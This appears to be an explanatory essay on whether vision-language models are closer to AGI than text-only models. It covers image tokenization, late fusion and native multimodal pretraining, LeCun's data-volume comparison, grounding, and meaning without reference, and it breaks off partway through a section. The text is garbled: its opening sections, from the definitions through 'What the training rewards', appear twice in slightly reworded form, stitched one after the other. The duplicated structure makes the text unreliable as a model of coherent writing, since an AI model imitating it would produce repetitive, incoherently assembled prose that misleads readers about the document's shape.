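# Are vision-language models closer to AGI than text-only models? The case for perception and its limits

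## How vision-language models work and what "closer to AGI" can mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A text-only model is a language model whose training data contained no images, sound or other sensory data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a very wide range of abilities, though definitions differ on whether those include sight and physical skill. AI researchers, philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether training a language model on images as well as text brings it closer to AGI.

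Some researchers think a model that knows the world only through words is missing something basic. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026), a paper from Meta and New York University with Yann LeCun among its senior authors, calls text "a lossy compression of reality" because a written description leaves out most of a scene and a reader cannot recover the rest. Opponents reply that people have written so much, about so many things, that text already contains most of what matters. Others think a general intelligence needs more than sight, and must also touch things, move them and observe the results.

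### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model updates each token's vector using the vectors before it, a step called attention. The vector for "bank" is therefore different after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token.

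Training scores those probabilities against real text. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the score, or loss, is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

that is, the sum, over all positions, of how badly the model guessed the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total down. Grammar, facts and some reasoning come along because they make the guesses better. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

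### One image, step by step

Software cuts a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and 768 pixels high into square patches, 32 pixels on a side. This gives 32 columns and 24 rows, or 768 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

Patches cannot be looked up in the word table, because hardly any two are identical. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the simplest substitute, a single learned layer called a projection layer. It converts the raw numbers of each patch into a vector as long as the model's word vectors (2,048 numbers in their largest model). The 768 patch vectors then join the words of the question, such as "What is the dog holding?", in one sequence. When the model computes the first word of its reply, attention draws on both the patches and the question.

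Because pictures have no natural reading order, some models process them differently from text. In the model that Tong and colleagues trained, each image patch can attend to every other patch in the same image, while each word can attend only to what comes before it.

Commercial models count images in much the same way. OpenAI divides the width and height in pixels by 32, rounds both up and multiplies them, which gives 768 patches for this photograph. For its GPT-6 Astra model it then applies a billing factor of 1.2, so the customer pays for 922 tokens. Customers can also choose a "low" detail setting, which shrinks the photograph to fit within 512 by 512 pixels and leaves 16 × 12 = 192 patches. On "high", a 2,048 by 2,048 image would need 4,096 patches, over the limit of 2,500, so the software first reduces it to 1,600 by 1,600. The Chinese company DeepSeek bills at most 384 tokens an image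 for an experimental model it released in August 2026. Some small print is therefore lost before the model processes the image, and a failure to read it may reflect a cost setting more than a lack of ability.

### Late fusion and native pre-training

Developers build these systems in two main ways. One, late fusion, attaches an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to a language model already trained on text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models*, found that most of the leading models up to early 2025 had a pretrained language model at their core. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is a typical case. Its encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions by pulling each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. A small projector network converts CLIP's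 output into vectors that the language model, Vicuna, can use. Developers can freeze the language model and train only the projector, or continue training the whole system on images and text.

Late fusion takes less compute to train because it reuses pretrained models. Its drawback, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the vision and language components were trained separately, on different data and for different objectives.

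Native multimodal pre-training instead trains one model from scratch on text and images together. Wu and colleagues did this with 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data, without a pretrained encoder. Tong and colleagues also trained their transformer from scratch, but by default they fed it images through a frozen pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2. So "native" comes in degrees. Companies also use the word, usually without saying how they trained the model. DeepSeek (2026) advertises "native visual understanding" in its V4.1-Flash model, which could describe either method.

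The difference matters for the AGI question because a late-fusion model learned most of what it knows from text. If it reasons well, we learn little about what images contributed. Tong and colleagues say they trained from scratch for this reason, because knowledge already in a pretrained language model gets mixed up with what it learns from images.

### What the training rewards

Wu and colleagues include image patches in the sequence but compute the training loss only on text tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the patches. They cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026, as another model trained this way.

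Suppose a training example pairs a beach photograph with the caption "A dog carrying a red ball". The loss falls if the image patches help the model guess "dog", "red" and "ball", but nothing in that example rewards keeping track of the clouds. Other captions will mention clouds, and over billions of tokens the captions cover a great deal. Still, a model trained this way learns to predict words given images. It never has to predict what the hidden side of the ball looks like, or where the dog will be a second later. It learns from pictures mostly through the words people attached to them, which I think is easy to miss in the phrase "trained on images". An attached encoder can bring in more. DINOv2, for instance, learned from images without captions.

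## How vision-language models work and what "closer to AGI" can mean

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A text-only model is a language model trained without images, sound or other sensory data. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across a very wide range of abilities, though definitions differ on whether these include sight and physical skill. AI researchers, philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether training a language model on images as well as text brings it closer to AGI.

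Some researchers think that a model that learns about the world only through words is missing something basic. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) calls text "a lossy compression of reality" because a written description leaves out most of a scene, and a reader cannot recover the rest. Opponents reply that people have written so much, about so many things, that text already contains most of what matters. Others think that a general intelligence needs more than vision, and must also touch things, move them and observe the results.

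### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses a table to replace each token with a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each vector using the vectors before it, so the vector for "bank" ends up different after "river" than after "savings". The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

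Training scores those probabilities against real text. For a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the score, or loss, is

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

that is, the sum, over all positions, of how badly the model guessed the token that actually came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, that position adds about 0.69 to the loss. If it gave 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the total down. Grammar, facts and some reasoning come along because they make the guesses better. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

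### One image, step by step

Software cuts a photograph 1,024 pixels wide and 768 pixels high into square patches, 32 pixels on a side, making 32 columns and 24 rows, or 768 patches. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one patch holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers.

A patch cannot be looked up in the word table, because hardly any two patches are identical. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the simplest substitute, a single learned layer called a projection layer. It converts the raw numbers of each patch into a vector as long as the model's word vectors (2,048 numbers in their largest model). The 768 patch vectors then enter the same sequence as the words of the question, such as "What is the dog holding?" When the model computes the first word of its reply, attention draws on both the patches and the question.

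Pictures have no natural reading order, and some models are designed to account for this. In the model that Tong and colleagues trained, patches from the same image attend to one another in both directions, while words attend only to what comes before them.

Commercial models count images in much the same way. OpenAI divides width and height by 32, rounds both up and multiplies them, which gives 768 for this photograph. For its GPT-6 Astra model it then multiplies by 1.2 and bills the customer for 922 tokens. If the customer chooses the "low" detail setting, the photograph shrinks to fit within 512 by 512 pixels, which leaves 16 × 12 = 192 patches. On "high", a 2,048 by 2,048 image would need 4,096 patches, over the limit of 2,500, so the software first reduces it to 1,600 by 1,600. The Chinese company DeepSeek bills at most 384 tokens an image for an experimental model it released in August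 2026. Shrinking an image removes some small print before the model processes it, so a failure to read that print may reflect a cost setting more than a lack of ability.

### Late fusion and native pre-training

Developers build these systems in two main ways. In late fusion, they take a language model already trained on text and attach an image encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into vectors. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models*, found that most of the leading models up to early 2025 had a pretrained language model at their core. LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is a typical case, combining the language model Vicuna with the image encoder CLIP. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, moving each image's vector closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. A small projector network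 converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use. Developers can freeze the language model and train only the projector, or continue training the whole system on images and text.

Late fusion is cheap because it reuses models that are already trained. Its drawback, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the vision and language components were trained separately, on different data and for different objectives.

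Native multimodal pre-training instead trains one model from scratch on text and images together. Wu and colleagues did this with 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data, without a pretrained encoder. Tong and colleagues also trained their transformer from scratch, but by default they fed it images through a frozen, pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2. Models can therefore be native to different degrees, and companies often use the word without saying how they trained the model. For example, DeepSeek (2026) advertises "native visual understanding" in its V4.1-Flash model, which could describe either method.

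The difference matters for the AGI question because a late-fusion model learned most of what it knows from text, so good reasoning by the model is weak evidence about what images contributed. Tong and colleagues give this as a reason for training from scratch, because knowledge already in a pretrained language model gets mixed up with whatever the model learns from images.

### What the training rewards

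Wu and colleagues compute the training loss only on text tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the image patches in the sequence. They cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from early 2026, as an example of the same practice.

Suppose a training example pairs a beach photograph with the caption "A dog carrying a red ball". The loss falls if the patches help the model guess "dog", "red" and "ball". Nothing in that example rewards keeping track of the clouds. Some other caption will mention clouds, of course, and over billions of tokens the captions cover a great deal. Still, a model trained this way learns to predict words given images. It never has to predict what the far side of the ball looks like, or where the dog will be a second later. Most of what it takes from pictures comes by way of the words that people attached to them. (An attached encoder can bring in more. DINOv2, for instance,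 learned from images without captions.)

Other models do have to predict images. Tong and colleagues add a second loss to the usual one for text. They take the vectors z₀ that the encoder produces for an image and blend them with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. At t = 0 the result is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The model receives the blend, along with whatever text or earlier frames came before, and must output z₀ − ε, the direction that leads from the noise to the image. The second loss is the squared error of that output, and it counts three times as heavily as the text loss. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and takes 25 steps along the directions it predicts, and then a decoder turns the result into pixels. With video, the same procedure trains the model to predict the next frame.

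This design follows Transfusion, a 2024 model that handles text tokens and continuous image vectors in a single transformer. Emu3, from the same year, instead converts images and video into a fixed set of discrete tokens, so ordinary next-token prediction works for them as well as for text. Janus and BAGEL keep two encodings of each image, one for understanding it and one for generating it. All of these go beyond a VLM in the strict sense, since they produce images as well as text.

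Most commercial chat models seem not to work like this, so a chatbot that can both describe and draw pictures may be using two models. When a user asks GPT-6 Astra for a picture, OpenAI passes the job to a separate GPT Image model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash takes in images and text but generates only text, according to the copy of its model card in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026).

### Which models accept images in late 2026

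Nearly all the leading AI models accept images. On 27 October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its Intelligence Index with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was leading the same firm's Progress Index. All three companies have for years sold models that accept images. Li and colleagues list GPT-4V and the first Gemini, both from 2023, and Claude 3, from 2024. Meta's *Image understanding* guide also describes image input for its models.

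The strongest clear exception is GLM-5.3, a text-only model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August 2026 it roughly tied Kimi K3, then the best model with openly released weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. (Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone can download and run a model whose weights are open.) In the October ranking, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which accepts images, shared first place among models with released weights, at 32 points each.

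That tie is limited evidence about the value of vision, because the two models also differ in architecture and training. Three quarters of the index's weight also goes to coding, science and general questions, most of which a model can probably attempt without image input. The tie does show that a text-only model could match the best openly available vision-language model on a broad test of useful work. But both scored 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 46 points in the same ranking, were released on 4 November.

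Text-only models are also becoming rarer. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April 2026, added image input to an experimental version in August, and replaced both with V4.1-Flash in September. Z.ai has released GLM-5.3-Flash, which its *Model Overview* describes as the first native multimodal model in the GLM-5 series. Commercial reasons could explain all of this, since customers want software that can read a screenshot or a scanned invoice, so the trend is poor evidence that developers have settled the question about AGI. It also makes that question harder to study from finished products, because fewer text-only models are left for comparison. A label such as "text in, text out" describes what a model accepts, which may differ from what its developer trained it on.

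### Three senses of "closer"

People who say that vision-language models are closer to AGI can mean at least three things.

People who call a model "closer to AGI" may mean that it already has more of the abilities AGI needs. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to find its way around a kitchen will say that a model with sight has plainly made progress. Someone who defines AGI by intellectual work done at a keyboard may see a smaller gain, though even office work is full of charts and screenshots. Much of this disagreement is about the definition of AGI, which experiments on models can't settle.

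A stronger claim is that vision improves a model's foundation, meaning that learning from images makes the model better at learning everything else, including skills that involve no pictures, such as reasoning about a route described in words. Tong and colleagues have something like this in mind when they complain that text misses the physics, geometry and causality of the world. Coverage can improve without changing the foundation. If a developer freezes a language model and adds an image encoder, the result can answer questions about photographs, but it handles plain text exactly as before.

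The foundation claim can be tested. The cleanest method is an ablation, in which researchers train two models identically, except that one gets no images, and compare them. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of images, video and similar data. Comparisons between products are much weaker evidence. In DeepSeek's comparison, its August model, which added vision, beat the earlier V4 Flash on six of seven benchmarks of text-based tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026). This result fits the foundation claim, but the later model may have had more training of every kind. DeepSeek also notes that on two of the agent benchmarks in its model card, the text-only version ignored images in the tasks, so part of the gain may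 come from being able to see the whole question.

The last sense is speed, meaning that work on vision-language models will reach AGI sooner. Vision-language models could be closer in either of the other senses without being closer in this one. Training on images might improve the foundation and still slow progress, because it uses computing power that could have gone to text. Wu and colleagues estimate that, with 0.3 image-text tokens for every text token, a native model needs about 17% more computation in total to predict text as well as a text-only one. A text-only system might also get good enough at programming and research to speed up the building of its own successors, with sight added near the end. In that case the text-only path would be faster, even though the model covers less. Apart from their argument about lossy compression, Tong and colleagues argue that good text is running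 out while the supply of visual data is practically endless, which would favor vision-language models on speed.

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering one of these claims with evidence about another. "It can't even see" is a point about coverage, and "text models write the best code" is a point about speed, so both can be true. Roboticists who argue that AGI needs a body often make two claims together. One is that AGI has to include physical skill, which is about coverage. The other is that a system can learn things by acting on the world that it can't learn by watching, which is about the foundation. The second could be right even if the first is only a choice of definition.

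## The case that models with vision are nearer to AGI

In February 2023 a team at Microsoft introduced Kosmos-1, a small model that takes in pictures as well as text. In their paper, *Language Is Not All You Need* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), they called the convergence of language, perception, action and world modeling "a key step toward artificial general intelligence". (A world model is an internal model of how a situation will change, including after an action.) They also called multimodal perception a necessity for AGI, because a system needs it to acquire knowledge and connect that knowledge to the real world. Kosmos-1 itself covered only the perception part of this program and had no way to act.

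Even if AGI requires sight, sight could be the last thing anyone adds. People who think vision-language models are nearer to AGI therefore have to show that sight helps along the way. Their arguments concern the tasks a model can take on, the information in what it sees, the supply of training data and the meaning of words.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more guarded case a month later, the day after GPT-4 came out, in a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). He gave two reasons for adding vision. It makes a network more useful because so much of the world is visual, and a network learns more about the world from images and text together than from text alone. He thought the second reason was less clear-cut than it seems. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and needs every other source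 of information available, while a network can read trillions of words and may learn from them much of what people learn by looking.

### Tasks that need sight

Huang and colleagues list jobs that a text-only model cannot do unaided, such as reading a screen, taking the figures off a receipt or guiding a robot. They add that nearly all software has a graphical interface, so a model that can read the screen does not need a separate connection to each program. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by 21 computer-vision researchers, Zhuang Liu of Princeton University writes that a robot or laboratory assistant that works on its own cannot depend on people to keep describing its surroundings.

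An image can help a model answer questions about a web page even when it already has the page's words. Huang and colleagues tested this with Kosmos-1. A text-only model trained on the same text corpora, given the words extracted from each page, got 7.6% of the answers exactly right. Kosmos-1 got 15.8% with the same words plus an image of the page, presumably because it could use the layout. With the image alone, it got only 3.8%. Kosmos-1, a 2023 model with 1.6 billion parameters, was bad at reading words in images, and later models are far better at it.

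Some definitions of AGI make the coverage argument decisive. *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI as an algorithm that can replicate any intellectual task that humans "or other animals" can do. Most of what a cat does depends on its senses, so a text-only system fails that definition. But late fusion can meet that requirement, so the argument gives strong reason to add vision at some point but little reason to train on images from the start.

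### Counting a child's bytes

The best-known argument for training on images compares a child with a language model. It comes from Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs a company called AMI Labs. He set it out in 2024 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data from the eyes at 20 megabytes a second:

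16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By these figures, the child has received nearly 60 times as much data as the model.

LeCun has since changed both numbers. His figure of 20 megabytes a second assumed that each eye has a million nerve fibers, each carrying ten bytes a second, according to *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025). In a later talk, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he put the rate at about one megabyte a second and the training text at 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he repeated the comparison in Paris in 2026, putting the child's visual input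 and the internet's text at about the same size.

| Version | Visual data rate | Child's input by age four | Training text | Child to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 interview | 20 MB a second | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | about 58 to 1 |
| Later talks | 1 MB a second | 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which LeCun rounds up to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ bytes | about 0.6 to 1 |

The lower rate is more believable, because estimates of what the optic nerve carries run from about 1 to 10 million bits a second, or at most 1.3 megabytes. At the lower rate, the child has received about as much data as the model rather than more. The child took four years to receive it, while a person would need 400,000 years to read the model's training text, but that difference matters little to a machine that reads thousands of times faster than a person. LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level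 intelligence. Since the totals are about equal, that conclusion has to rest on what the visual data contains.

Byte counts are also a poor measure of content. Lex Fridman raised this when interviewing LeCun, suggesting that language is already highly compressed. The sentence "The glass fell off the table and broke" takes about 40 bytes, while two seconds of watching it happen takes two million at the lower rate. The sentence gives nearly everything to someone who only wants to know what happened. Someone trying to learn how glass breaks would get much more from watching, because the sentence leaves out the bounce, the spread of the pieces and the order in which things happened.

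LeCun accepted that text may carry more information per byte, but argued that this makes it weaker as training data. Language models learn by self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts hidden parts of its data from the visible parts. This only works if the parts are related. Most of each video frame can be predicted from the one before, and a system can learn from this that objects persist and move smoothly. Perfectly compressed data would look like random noise, leaving nothing to predict and so nothing to learn.

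The reply is right about the extreme case, but text is far from it. Next-token prediction works as well as it does because sentences are full of regularities too. LeCun's own experience also counts against a simple rule that more redundancy means more learning. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he recalls working on video prediction for at least ten years because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". Learning from video proved much harder than learning from text. Much of a video is predictable, but much of it is detail that nobody could predict, like the movement of leaves on a windy day, and a system has to separate the two. LeCun proposes doing this by predicting an abstract summary of the scene instead of its pixels.

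Children's exposure to language is a better starting point for the argument than LeCun's byte count. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, while GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, some 8,000 times as many. Something other than the quantity of words must explain how children learn to talk. It could be their senses, but it could also be inborn abilities or the back-and-forth of conversation. Children who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data LeCun counts. That is a serious problem for the claim that general intelligence requires sight. It is less of a problem for LeCun's broader view that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world, because blind children do plenty of both.

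### Training data beyond text

Like Tong and colleagues, LeCun argues that good text is scarce and visual data plentiful. According to the notes in Le, LeCun estimates that 10¹³ tokens is nearly all the good text publicly available, and that 16,000 hours of video, as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, are uploaded to YouTube about every 30 minutes.

But a billion hours of video could contain little that is new. Liu warns in the white paper that large image and video collections can be repetitive, narrow or biased. Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University, another contributor, observes that a model learns nothing extra from a million copies of one training example, and thinks diversity matters more than scale.

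Learning from video also takes a lot of computing power. Text is already divided into words, and its writers have chosen what to mention, but a model learning from pixels has to work out for itself what to keep and what to ignore. Liu, who still favors scaling, guesses that some kinds of visual intelligence may take 1,000 or even 10,000 times as much effective computing and data processing as language training did. Ramanan mentions that OpenAI discontinued its video generator, Sora, apparently because it cost too much to run. If Liu's guess is close, the limit on learning from video is computing power, and the endless supply of video helps only developers who can afford to process it.

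Most vision-language models could not use much of that supply anyway. Kosmos-1, for example, learned only by predicting text, so uncaptioned video would have given it nothing to predict. The supply argument therefore supports models that predict images or video.

### Words and the things they name

The last argument is about grounding, or whatever connects a system's words to the things they refer to. Someone who has only read about lemons knows that people call them yellow and sour, but the claim is that seeing one adds something further reading would not. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu, of Cambridge and Stanford, give a practical version of this in the white paper. People put into words what they find worth telling one another, and nobody has written down exactly how a particular stroller folds or how dough responds to a rolling pin. A camera can record these details even if nobody has described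 them.

Huang and colleagues tested a small part of the idea by asking Kosmos-1 and their text-only model questions about everyday objects, entirely in words. When asked to choose an object's typical color from eleven options, Kosmos-1 scored 76.1% and the text-only model 61.4%. On a second color test, they scored 73.1% and 63.4%. The scores were closer, 94.2% and 92.7%, when the question was whether one object is larger than another, perhaps because people write about size more reliably than about color. Across eight ordinary language tests, the two models scored about the same (60.5% for Kosmos-1 and 61.1% for the text-only model when neither saw examples first).

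Learning from images helped with visual facts and did little for anything else. Even some of the color gain may have come from text. The text-only model trained on the same text corpora as Kosmos-1, but Kosmos-1 also trained on image captions and web pages with pictures. Captions often mention colors, which would have given it more examples of phrases like "yellow lemon". A text-only model trained on the captions without the pictures would have separated the effect of the images from that of the extra text.

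The team also gave Kosmos-1 50 Raven's matrices, puzzles in which one picks the picture that completes a pattern. It got 11 right (22%), and a version without extra training on written instructions got 13 (26%). The team called this a promising sign of nonverbal reasoning, but random guessing would get about 8 right on average (17%) and would match these scores fairly often.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, led the creation of ImageNet, the photo collection behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and later co-founded the company World Labs. Her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds* argues that people build the rest of their thinking on spatial intelligence, the ability to perceive three-dimensional space, imagine changes in it and act within it. Drivers use it when they park, picturing the gap between the bumper and the curb. Watson and Crick used it to work out the structure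 of DNA by building physical models until the parts fitted. Li regards language models as knowledgeable but cut off from the world they describe. She proposes a world model that can generate consistent three-dimensional scenes, take in many kinds of input and predict what an action will do.

Li's examples show that people often reason spatially, but it is less clear that machines have to. A program can work out whether two molecules fit together from a list of coordinates, which is text, without picturing anything. Li's argument also supports the case for today's vision-language models less than it may seem to, since she says that they too are poor at judging distance, size and orientation.

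### Starting from vision

LeCun goes further than Li and thinks vision-language models are a mistake at this stage. He told Fridman that their developers use language "as a crutch" to make up for weak vision systems. He thinks adding images might improve a language model but would not give it even a cat's understanding of the world. He wants machines to learn how the world works by watching it, and to combine that with language afterwards. Anyone who cites his calculation in favor of vision-language models is drawing a conclusion he rejects.

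Kataoka and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Visual General Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference. They ask whether general intelligence could emerge from visual experience, as broad abilities did when developers trained large models on text. One of their reasons is that animals had sophisticated eyes about half a billion years ago, long before humans had language, so vision may be a foundation of intelligence rather than just one of its inputs. But that history only describes how intelligence evolved in animals, and the same introduction notes that GPT-3 acquired broad abilities without images, sound or a body.

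The contributors write separate sections and disagree with one another. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind favors video generators, arguing that a model learns more when its training task is harder. A network that only has to label photographs can rely on shortcuts, such as answering "cow" whenever there is grass in the picture. A network that has to generate the scene must also get the cow's shape, the lighting and the shadows right. Video is the most general form of the task, because a still image is a video in which nothing moves. By the same reasoning, a model that learns from images only by predicting captions has an easier task and more room for shortcuts, although Geirhos does not say so.

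Geirhos's evidence comes from Google's video generator Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), he and his colleagues prompted the model without training it on any of the tasks. For example, they gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video of something travelling through it, and Veo 3 produced an eight-second clip. It could outline objects, detect edges, sharpen blurry images and solve some mazes this way. Two years earlier, Xie and colleagues had complained that computer vision still needed a different network for nearly every task and had no unifying system like GPT. Geirhos thinks video models are becoming that system, and compares Veo 3 to early language models.

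The Veo 3 paper notes that a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the video generator starts work, and for some tasks the solution probably comes from the language model. The paper treats the two as a single system. However, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve several of the key tasks from the image alone, so the rewriter is unlikely to account for all the results. In the white paper, Wu and Wu raise a more basic doubt. A model that makes a convincing video of a falling cup knows what falling cups look like, but it may have no representation of mass or friction. That gap appears only when someone tries to use the model to act on a cup.

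Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg gives language a later and smaller role than Geirhos does. Asano wants a system that learns continuously from what it sees, as a baby does, without labels and without going back over a stored dataset. Depth, motion, containment and the persistence of objects exist before anyone names them, so in his view a system should learn these first. People would then use language to question, direct and teach a system that already understands its surroundings. Asano doubts that a bigger transformer will be enough, though in a footnote he calls scaling up video generators a reasonable bet for a more practical version of the goal. His proposal is a research program, and nobody has yet built the system.

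Such a system would be valuable as evidence even if it turned out to be a poor route to AGI, because researchers cannot tell from existing models what sight contributes by itself. Kataoka and colleagues concede that in vision-language models it "remains difficult to isolate" which abilities come from visual experience and which from the language model. Tong and colleagues trained from scratch because of this difficulty. Veo 3 has a similar problem, since it takes its instructions in words. Kataoka and colleagues therefore think it may be too early to ask whether vision has become a path to general intelligence. They think researchers should first find out whether intelligence can emerge from visual experience at all.

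## The case that text alone carries enough

People who think AGI can do without images point to how much language models have learned from text. GPT-3 was trained only on text, yet it could write, translate and answer questions about the physical world. The usual explanation is that people write about their dealings with the world, such as late trains, how to bleed a radiator or who caused a crash, so regularities in the world produce regularities in text. The strongest version of the claim is that whatever part of the world matters to people shows up in language. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) describes the claim this way but disputes much of the evidence for it.

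Someone who has never seen a map, but has read thousands of travel diaries that mention how long each train journey took, could work out roughly where the towns lie relative to one another, given enough journey times. Their map might be a mirror image of the real one, since reflection doesn't change distances. This is possible because the layout of the towns affected every journey, even though no single diary contains the map. But the reader would learn nothing about the color of the station roofs if no traveler mentioned it.

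### Meaning as a web of concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill of DeepMind built a theory of meaning on a similar idea in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They were answering critics who said that a text-only model cannot mean anything by its words, because nothing connects them to objects. They reply that people often understand words without such a connection. "Justice" has no object to point at, and anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion" though none exists.

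Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on what stamps look like. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house or stamps that exist only online, and they would still be stamps because people would pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mostly in its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery". When credit cards were introduced, people could infer that a card would buy a stamp without looking at a stamp again.

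Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can teach those relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. They also point to AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training included no zinc ions, but it often correctly predicts a protein's shape around the place where one belongs.

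The AlphaFold example also shows the argument's limit. Zinc leaves a clear trace in the shape of the protein around it, but the way dough gives under a rolling pin leaves much less of one in written English, so the argument has to be made separately for each kind of knowledge.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference, the link between a word and a thing, as one optional part of a concept. But they also cite studies in which models trained on several modalities matched human judgments better than text-only models did, and they think that perception and agency like ours may give machines the richest understanding. For them, adding a sense such as vision is like discovering that water is H₂O, which enriched a concept that already had a meaning.

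*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual role theory traditionally requires more than associations between words. It also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine, so a model that merely associates stamps with letters would fall short. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different defense of text-only models, in which Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model may inherit reference from the community whose words it reads. It also mentions a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

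### Two models, one map

If text really does carry the structure of the world, a model that has only read about things should organize them much as a model that has only seen them does. Imagine that each model's vectors held just two numbers:

| Item | Text-only model | Image-only model |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

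The two models give the same similarity scores, even though their numbers look unrelated. Researchers measure the similarity of two items by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. In the text-only model, dog and wolf score 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. In the image-only model, they score 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8, which is also 0.8. Dog and truck score −0.6 in both models, and wolf and truck score 0. The two models have the same geometry, and a quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), converts the text-only model's vectors into the image-only model's. Someone who has worked out that rule from these three items can use the text-only model's vector for "fox", say (0.96, 0.28), to predict that the image-only model will place a picture of a fox at (−0.28, 0.96).

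Something similar works with real models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT (2024), collects the evidence. Merullo and colleagues connected an image model to a language model with a single linear projection, which can stretch and skew a map as well as turn it. The combined system did well at captioning images and answering questions about them. Sharma and colleagues asked text-only language models to write code that draws pictures, and the drawings were good enough to train a decent vision system. Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between a language model's vectors for color words largely match how similar people judge the colors to be. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same layout by counting which colors appear together in photographs.

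The projection result is weaker than it may seem because researchers have to fit the projection to images paired with text. It shows that the two maps are compatible, but the text-only model could not have connected them without those pairs.

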